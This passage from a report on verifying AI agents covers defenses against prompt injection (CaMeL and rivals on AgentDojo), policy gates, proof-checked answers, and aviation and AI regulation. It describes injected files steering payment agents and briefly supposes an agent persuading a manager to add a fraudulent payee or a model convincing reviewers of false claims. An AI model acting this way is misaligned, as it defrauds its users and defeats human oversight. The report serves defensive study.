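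Some tasks, such as paying a bill in a file, require the agent to act on untrusted data, so the language has a command, *endorse*, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues ran 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and two succeeded. Both were on a task in which the user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the threats they meant to stop. This method can prevent such attacks only by forbidding the endorsement, which also stops the agent from paying genuine bills from files.

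A low rate of successful attacks can also overstate what the checks contribute. Garby and colleagues classed 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests as trivial, because the attack needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include. Only the other 47 test data tracking.

#### How much work the agents still complete

CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks in its designers' main test, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent, according to Yu and colleagues. With other models, the drop in tasks completed ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. Outside tests have been less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number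 of banking tasks it completed.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced a related system, FIDES, and reported only a modest loss in task completion. When Palumbo and colleagues enforced the FIDES policy through FORGE, their agent completed 33 per cent of tasks. The two results don't contradict each other, because Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard agent, which can't hide untrusted data from the model as the FIDES planner can.

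| System | What it guarantees | Benchmark | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with protection | Who writes the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Material the agent reads can't rewrite its plan, and labelled data goes only where the policy allows | AgentDojo | 84 and 77 per cent (designers); 67 to 71 and 38 per cent (Garby and colleagues, banking only) | Engineers, as code |
| FORGE | A call that the policy denies never runs | AgentDojo | 84 and 63 per cent | People, or a language model whose translation people check |
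| FORGE | The same | τ²-bench, airline | 75 and 82 per cent | The same |
| NOMOS | A call that breaks a compiled rule never runs | AgentDojo, banking only | 79 and 71 per cent | A language model, from the company's written policy |
| LLMbda | Untrusted data can't affect trusted results without an endorsement | AgentDojo, banking only | About the same as CaMeL without its policies | Developers of the tools, though the model chooses what to endorse |

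The tests used different models, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. The banking tests also have only 16 ordinary tasks, and the loss that Yu and colleagues measured could be due to chance. CaMeL may lose fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts. Better planning won't help with a task that requires the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted document.

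### Who writes the policy

Before a gate can enforce a policy written in ordinary language, someone has to turn the policy into rules that a program can check. In an example from *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), one such rule is that all details of a calendar event must be kept private from anyone who isn't attending.

Developers increasingly ask a language model to write the first draft of the rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used one model to write rules and another to criticise them. On MedAgentBench, a benchmark for medical agents, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones.

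The drafts contain errors that a person would be unlikely to make. Yu and colleagues' model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the tools for logging in. Their compiler found structural defects in 37 per cent of the draft airline rules and 13 per cent of the retail ones, and repaired or rejected them. Among calls that changed a booking or other record, the finished gate reduced policy violations from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for retail. The gate applies its rules without exception, so the remaining violations presumably involve policy clauses that the rules left out or stated too weakly.

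*ActGov* (2026) adds two safeguards. A solver must find no case where the new rules violate a fixed set of security requirements, and an administrator must review the rules. The solver can catch a rule that contradicts those requirements, but if they omit something, such as a delivery record for each invoice, only the administrator might notice.

The information the model works from also matters. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. A policy based on a request to "pay the bill, like last month" can't specify which account to pay, because the request doesn't identify it. Attacks against Progent succeeded 5.6 per cent of the time, while none succeeded against rules based on the bank's standing policy. Yu and colleagues work for a company and were testing a competing design, though they ran both systems with the same model,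 tasks and attacks.

### Answers that come with a proof

Agents also produce code and answers, and a user can refuse any that arrive without a proof. Suppose the payment agent writes a script to sort unpaid invoices by date. The company specifies that the output must contain exactly the same invoices as the input, in date order, and runs the script only if a checker accepts a proof that the script does this. This is proof-carrying code produced by a language model, and it has become more practical as AI has made proofs easier to write.

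Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, extend the idea to any answer that a verifier can check. For an input $x$ with the correct answer $F(x)$, a model $P$ proposes an answer $y$ and then responds to questions from a verifier $V$. The verifier is sound with error $s$ if

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ from } P] \le s \quad \text{for every } P,\ x \text{ and } y \ne F(x).$$

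"Every $P$" includes models with unlimited computing power and complete information about how the verifier works. The guarantee therefore holds no matter which model is used, just as the limit on payments does.

Their experiment used greatest common divisors. Suppose a model claims that the largest number dividing both 84 and 30 is 6. As proof it supplies the numbers $-1$ and $3$, and the verifier checks that 6 divides both inputs and that

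$$84 \times (-1) + 30 \times 3 = 6.$$

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model claimed 12, the verifier would reject it because 12 doesn't divide 30. If it claimed 3, no proof would work, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6. Here $s = 0$, so no model can get a wrong answer accepted.

Even with a sound verifier, a model may fail to prove its correct answers. Amit and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. An ordinary one was right 99.8 per cent of the time but gave no proofs. A model trained on examples of proofs proved its answer for 60.3 per cent of inputs, and one also trained on intermediate steps of the calculation reached 96.0 per cent. In the other 4 per cent of cases, the user gets no accepted answer and needs a fallback, such as asking again or using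 a conventional program.

Many verifiers use randomness. For example, suppose a model claims that $C$ is the product of two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$. The verifier picks a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and checks whether $A(Br) = Cr$, which takes far less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$. A wrong $C$ passes at most half the time, so it passes 23 independent checks with probability at most $2^{-23}$, about one in eight million. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tests language-model agents on six families of tasks whose verifiers have error probabilities below this level.

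In theory, such methods apply to much more than arithmetic. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies them to AI safety, using proofs that an honest model can produce in a reasonable time and a verifier can check in little more time than it takes to read the input. But someone has to define the correct answer formally, design the verifier and prove it sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that Amit and colleagues' method and similar ones rely on hand-built verifiers. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each kind of problem.

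### Advice and persuasion

How much a checker can confirm depends on how much of the task has a formal definition.

| Task | What a checker can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Find a greatest common divisor | The answer | Nothing |
| Write a sorting script | The script meets its specification | Whether the company specified what it wants |
| Plan delivery routes | No lorry exceeds its load or the driver's hours on the given map | Whether the map is accurate |
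| Pay an invoice | The payee, the amount and the limit | Whether the company owes the money |
| Summarise a contract | Every quotation appears in the contract | Whether the summary omits an important clause |
| Advise a patient | The arithmetic of the dose | Whether the treatment suits the patient |
| Write a fundraising letter | The length and the recipient | Whether the letter manipulates its reader |

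For the last three tasks, a person or another model has to judge the result. Suppose a reviewer questions the model over five rounds and has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw in each. If the rounds are independent, the chance of missing it in all five is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2 per cent. But a reviewer who misses the flaw in one round because they don't understand the subject will probably miss it in the others too, so the chance stays near 30 per cent.

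*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) acknowledges that an earlier theory of such conversations assumed an ideal reviewer and independent rounds. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses a language model as the reviewer and claims no formal soundness, because the reviewer can accept a flawed argument near the limit of its competence. Either kind of review may catch many errors, but how many depends on the reviewer and on how persuasive the model is. A better model could do worse under review if it had become better at convincing people of false claims, whereas persuasiveness does not help a model with the divisor verifier.

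The payment gate has the same limitation. The agent can't edit the list of payees, but it can write to the manager who edits it. If it persuades the manager to add a fraudulent supplier, the gate will allow payments of up to £1,000 a day to that supplier.

### Testing whether checked actions are enough

*Bounded Agents* (2026) includes a test that assumes the model is already compromised. The test sends the benchmark's malicious tool call directly to the enforcement layer, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks. Researchers could extend this test to a company's real work by giving an attacking team full control of the model and rewarding the team for any harm an outside panel recognises, whether or not a rule forbids it. They would fix the policies in advance and choose tasks at random from those people use agents for, including writing to customers and advising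 managers.

They would then count separately the harms from forbidden actions that the gate allowed, from actions through channels it didn't cover, and from actions that every rule permitted. Engineers can fix errors in the gate and extend it to more channels. Harms that the rules permit are harder to prevent, because stricter rules also block useful work. If the team could do little more damage than a dishonest employee with the same permissions, checked actions would be enough for most of those jobs.

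The researchers would also have to report how much work the agents completed and how often they needed a person's approval. *Bounded Agents* found that its checks lowered the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated approvals, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts the requests for approval across all tasks. An agent that asks before every payment might pass the security test but save the company no time. If most of the damage came from what the agents wrote to customers and managers, better checks on payments would not reduce it, and the company would need evidence about the model itself.

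## What a certificate requirement would take to run

An aircraft maker can already give regulators a proof in place of some tests. Software in civil aircraft normally follows an industry standard, DO-178. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. The maker decides whether to use a proof, and the regulator decides whether the evidence as a whole is good enough.

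### How older rules treat proof

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus used this option on parts of the critical software in its A380, A350 and A400M aircraft. An engineer writes down in logic what each small function must compute, then writes the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that the two match. These proofs replaced tests of individual functions and took less effort overall, largely because they make software easier to maintain.

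To use this permission, the maker has to justify every assumption in a proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send. If the proof is about the source code, the maker must also show that the property still holds after compilation. Someone has to check that the requirements specify an output for every input, and look for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools. Airbus still tests the assembled software on its hardware.

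According to Moy and Ledinot, nobody had attributed a death to aircraft software that failed to implement its requirements in the two decades after the aviation software standard DO-178B appeared in 1992. Software that meets its requirements can still cause deaths if those requirements are wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The design allowed this, so a proof that the code matched the design would not have prevented the crashes.

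Railway standards go a little further and recommend formal proof. ISO/IEC (2025) lists EN 50128, a European standard for railway software, among them. The standard "highly recommends" formal proof at its two highest safety levels, so a supplier who uses another method has to explain why.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, require proof only at the seventh and highest level. There, the developer must prove that a formal version of the high-level design matches a formal specification, but still relies on testing to check that the code matches the design. Products need to reach that level only if a customer or regulator insists on it, and very few have.

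These precedents support giving credit for proofs, or requiring them for a few critical products. None requires a proof for everything it covers. Even DO-333, which only permits proofs, was hard to use at first. NASA expected companies and regulators to need more guidance than the supplement gave, and its 2012 contract with Boeing and Rockwell Collins led to *DO-333 Case Studies*.

### What aviation regulators ask of neural networks

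Conventional aviation tests measure how much of the code they exercise. An inspector learns almost nothing about a neural network from this measure, because a single input can exercise the whole network, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Regulators have responded mainly by keeping neural networks out of the most dangerous jobs.

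Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if the developer trains the network in advance on labelled examples. The joint industry standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, has similar limits. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers networks up to level C, provided they don't learn in service. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

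EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). In a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference that September, EASA asked for evidence in proportion to the risk, including robustness tests, version control and monitoring in use, but didn't mention formal proof.

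In its September paper, EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an aviation company may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies what the tool produces. A certificate regime could borrow this principle and let a company use any AI it liked to find proofs, as long as an independent checker confirmed them.

#### The Collins trial

In the ForMuLA project, which finished in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a real product. Collins's network estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, for use by maintenance crews on the ground. They checked whether the estimate stays stable when sensor readings change slightly, and whether it moves in the expected direction when the readings change. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark based on this work, with shifts of 5 to 20 per cent from a chosen reading.

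After the trial, EASA identified some formal methods as an efficient way to meet certain objectives in its guidance. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* also concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues later wrote that EASA was still exploring formal methods for networks. The trial is therefore good evidence that a regulator can use such proofs, but only for a small network whose mistakes a mechanic can catch.

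In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins proposes two ways to start. Regulators could approve level D networks largely on tests, since a failure at that level is minor. They could approve networks with a few numerical inputs up to level A if the developer justified the absence of unintended behaviour by formal proof, other mathematics or extremely dense testing. Networks that take images as input would have to wait.

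The first route already works in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on a method for approving a small Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins supplied a description of the network, its training data and its test results. For the second route, Cofer gives an example of what proof tools can add. His team used the verifier Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft turns away from a dangerously close one flying in the same direction, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

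Research on the hardest cases has begun. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) concerns a learned system at level A, a higher level than the draft industry standard would allow.

Outside aviation, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out how to apply formal methods to the robustness of neural networks. It covers four properties: whether outputs stay stable, how sensitive they are to the inputs, which inputs matter, and which outputs the network can reach. A regulator could refer to it instead of inventing its own terms, but would still have to decide how stable the outputs must be.

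### What AI law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out a *conformity assessment* before sale, showing that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most of the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. Products that already need an outside inspection, such as many medical devices, still need one. The Act doesn't require a mathematical proof in either case.

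These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Act's requirements reach aircraft through aviation law instead, and EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal to bring them into that law.

California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have had the state designate private bodies to approve developers' safety practices. It would also have given some protection in court to developers who passed. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither bill required proofs of safety, but bodies like these could run a proof checker if a later law required them.

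### Running the scheme

In proof-carrying code, the recipient publishes the safety policy. Under a law, the regulator would do this, since the public bears the risk. A carmaker that wrote its own specification for the braking gate could assume dry roads and pass easily. But regulators lack the expertise to write every specification, and committees that include industry are slow. The aviation committee started in 2019 and was still working on its standard in 2026. Ammann adds that a specification contains choices about acceptable risk, so the people it affects should have some say in it. A workable split would be for the regulator to set the property to be proved and the minimum operating domain, and for the company to supply the measurements and the proof.

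Running the proof checker is the easy part. The regulator could run at least two independent checkers on every proof, and publish the proof so that r developers' rivals and researchers could repeat the check. It would need most of its staff to read specifications and question assumptions.

#### The version that people actually use

Ammann points out that someone who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. The usual tool for this is a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. The certificate lists the fingerprint of each verified program, and the car recalculates them whenever it starts. If any fingerprint doesn't match, the car disables self-driving.

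A fingerprint identifies software but not brake pads. For physical parts, the regulator has to rely on serial numbers, inspections and measurements.

Updates make this harder. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires an impact analysis whenever the hardware or software that runs a network changes, and an earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically. Under the AI Act, a provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system has to assess it again. A certificate can be more exact about what an update voids, because its proof depends on a known list of things:

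| Change to the car | What the company has to redo |
|---|---|
| It retrains the driving network | Nothing, if the gate still checks every command |
| It patches the gate's program | The proof and the check |
| It fits a different processor | The proof about the compiled program, and the timing tests |
| It fits cheaper tyres | The braking trials, and the proof if the car now brakes less well than the world model assumes |
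| It allows driving on wet roads | The world model, the proof and the trials |
| Somebody finds a fault in the checker | Only the check, with a repaired checker |

A certificate requirement can delay urgent security patches. Suppose an attacker finds a hole in the gate's software that the specification didn't cover. The patched version has no certificate until someone repairs the proof, so a strict rule would keep the vulnerable version, which is still certified, on the road. A regulator could let the company install the patch at once but limit the car to walking pace until the new proof passes. A hospital can't always slow down like this, so a regulator would also need an emergency procedure. It should publish how often companies use the procedure, because the requirement no longer works if they use it for every release.

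#### Secrets and open weights

Companies guard their models closely, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for statistical approval of AI, objects that formal verifiers need complete access to a network's architecture and weights. It also puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, although the latest competition tools have proved narrow properties of much larger networks. The access objection applies to proofs about the network itself, whereas a company using a gate would only have to disclose the gate.

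For proofs about the weights, the company could let a regulator run the checker inside a sealed computer on its premises. It could also use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of convincing others that a valid proof exists without showing it to them. Ammann names both approaches as starting points but says that adapting them to this scale needs more work. In any case, the specification and the assumptions should be public, because outsiders need to read them to tell what the company has proved.

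A developer who releases a model's weights openly can publish a certificate beside them, and a user can compare fingerprints and run the checker, but the certificate no longer applies if the user trains the model further. A guarantee that depends on a gate doesn't cover downloaded weights, because anyone can run them without the gate. A regulator can enforce a certificate rule on a bank or a carmaker that uses an open model, since it can inspect what they operate, but it can't enforce the rule on somebody running the model at home unless the chips themselves prevent the model from running.

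### Whether chips could refuse uncertified code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful chips run only software with a valid proof. A chip could check short proofs itself, since Necula and Lee's checker took only milliseconds. For very long proofs, it would be more practical for an outside checker to confirm the proof and sign the program's fingerprint. The chip would then only have to verify the signature, and many devices already verify signatures before loading their basic software.

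Relying on signatures brings back some of the need for trust that proof-carrying code was meant to remove, because anyone who holds or steals the signing key can approve an unsafe program. Requiring signatures from several organisations, each with its own checker, would reduce this risk.

The chip also has to check the fingerprint of a model's weights, which are just data to the software that runs the model. If the chip checks only the software, someone can load an approved program and give it the weights of a forbidden model. Reading a terabyte of weights at ten gigabytes a second takes 100 seconds, which is tolerable at start-up. But every user who adapts a model, even slightly, creates a new fingerprint that somebody has to approve. On a general-purpose chip, someone could also disguise a model as ordinary scientific computing.

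Attackers could also target the lock itself. The fault that Claude found in Caliptra was in a component with exactly this job, and a chip's owner has physical access to it and years to try to break it. Chips already sold have no such lock. Ammann thinks international consensus on gates has become less likely, so buyers could probably find unlocked chips abroad for some time.

An imperfect lock could still be useful if breaking it costs more than it is worth. A government could test this by installing locked chips in one data centre and paying several teams to try to run an unlisted model on them. It would compare the cost of the cheapest successful attack with the price of renting unlocked chips, and count how often the lock blocked legitimate work. Until such a trial succeeds, lawmakers can rely on chips to help operators prove which software they run, but not to prevent others from running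 unlisted models.

### A certificate for the braking gate

A usable certificate has to tell an inspector what the proof depends on and who is responsible for each part. For the braking gate, with the sensor errors that its engineers allowed for, it might read as follows:

| Entry | Content | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Fingerprints of the gate's compiled program, the kernel that isolates it and the sensor software; the model of processor | The carmaker, and the car at every start |
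| Specification | The gap to a stationary obstacle ahead never falls below zero | The regulator |
| Operating domain | Dry, level roads; one lane; speeds up to 25 m/s; obstacles that come into view at least 100 metres away | The regulator and the carmaker |
| World model | The car accelerates by at most 2 m/s² during each half-second between decisions; full braking slows it by at least 5 m/s², starting at once | The carmaker, from track trials |
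| Assumptions | The measured gap is at most 3 metres too long, and the measured speed at most 0.5 m/s too low; every command to the motor, brakes and steering passes through the gate, which keeps the car in its lane | The carmaker, with outside testers |
| Proof | The file, and its fingerprint | Nobody, since anyone can check it |
| Checker | Names and versions of two independent checkers that accepted the proof | The regulator |
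| Expiry | Two years after the last brake service, or on any change that voids an entry above | The owner and the garage |

The certificate needs an expiry date because the proof assumes a minimum braking deceleration, and brakes wear. Suppose trials show that new brakes provide at least 8 m/s² and lose at most 1.5 m/s² a year. They could fall to the certified minimum of 5 m/s² after $(8-5)/1.5 = 2$ years, so the certificate expires then. If an inspection finds that they have fallen below the minimum sooner, the certificate lapses that day.

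Writing the entries out also helps people find mistakes that a checker would never find. An engineer who reads the world model may notice that the words "starting at once" are wrong, because real brakes take a moment to build up pressure. If that takes 0.2 seconds, a car at 21.5 m/s travels another 4.3 metres before braking. The gate then has to measure a gap of about 64 metres, instead of 59.73, before it lets a car at a measured 20 m/s accelerate.

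Track trials have to support the braking figure. If the car achieves 5 m/s² in all of 3,000 independent full stops, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is one stop in 1,000. The certificate should include that bound beside the braking assumption, because the guarantee in use is no stronger than the assumption.

The certificate covers a narrow operating domain that excludes moving traffic, wet roads, and pedestrians who step out closer than 100 metres. As it stands, it would suit a shuttle inside a fenced depot, but a regulator who accepted it for city streets would be approving a system that nobody had proved safe there.

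### Four ways to write the rule

Lawmakers could require proof for every AI system, for systems above some level of risk, or for named components such as gates and kernels. They could also leave proof optional and give developers credit for it within a safety case.

| Rule | Who could comply today | What it would block | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for every system | Makers of small controllers and of simple systems behind gates | Chatbots, most systems that read images, and much harmless software | Companies prove something trivial, such as that every reply ends |
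| Proof above a risk threshold | Makers of dangerous machines with well-understood physics | Frontier models and high-risk uses of large networks | Companies split a system up, or describe its use so that it falls below the threshold |
| Proof for named components | Suppliers of gates, kernels, gateways and firmware | Unverified versions of those components, and fast updates to them | Companies move risky functions into components that the rule doesn't name |
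| Credit within a safety case | Any developer with a safety case | Nothing, unless the rest of the case is weak | An impressive proof about a minor part distracts reviewers from the main danger |

A certificate requirement for every AI system works only if every system can have a worthwhile specification. A regulator could test this before any law is passed by drawing 50 AI products on sale at random, paying experts to write a specification for each, and comparing the specifications with complaints and accidents from the past year. If most of the recorded harms involved no violation of a specification, certificates would have prevented few of them. Chatbots would very likely fail to qualify for a meaningful certificate. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concluded that existing verification methods can't feasibly scale to give meaningful guarantees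 for foundation models, the large models behind chatbots.

For the same reason, a threshold rule would for now ban the most powerful models, as Tegmark and Omohundro accept. Aviation regulators similarly keep machine learning out of levels A and B, but airlines can use conventional software there instead, and no conventional program does what a frontier model does. The rule also depends on people agreeing about what counts as high risk. To test this, a regulator could give the same 20 systems to several assessors who can't confer, and ask a separate team to redesign each system on paper so that it falls below the threshold. If the assessors often disagreed or the team usually succeeded, companies would escape the rule by choosing their assessor or changing their paperwork.

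The rule for named components requires things that engineers have already built. Its weakness is that an attacker will look for whatever isn't on the list. A government could test the rule by applying it for a year at some of its own data centres and leaving similar ones unchanged. Hired attackers would try to steal dummy model weights from all of the centres, without knowing which had verified components. The comparison would have to include how long each centre took to install urgent patches, since slower patching could cancel out the benefit.

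Giving proofs credit within a safety case is closest to what DO-178C already does, and it would disrupt developers least. It works only if reviewers can tell a relevant proof from an irrelevant one. When a regulator tests its reviewers with planted flaws, it could add a valid proof about some harmless part of the system to half of their copies of the flawed safety case. If the reviewers who saw the proof approved the flawed system more often, the regulator would need to limit the credit to specific claims, as aviation does by letting a proof replace only the tests of the requirement it proves.
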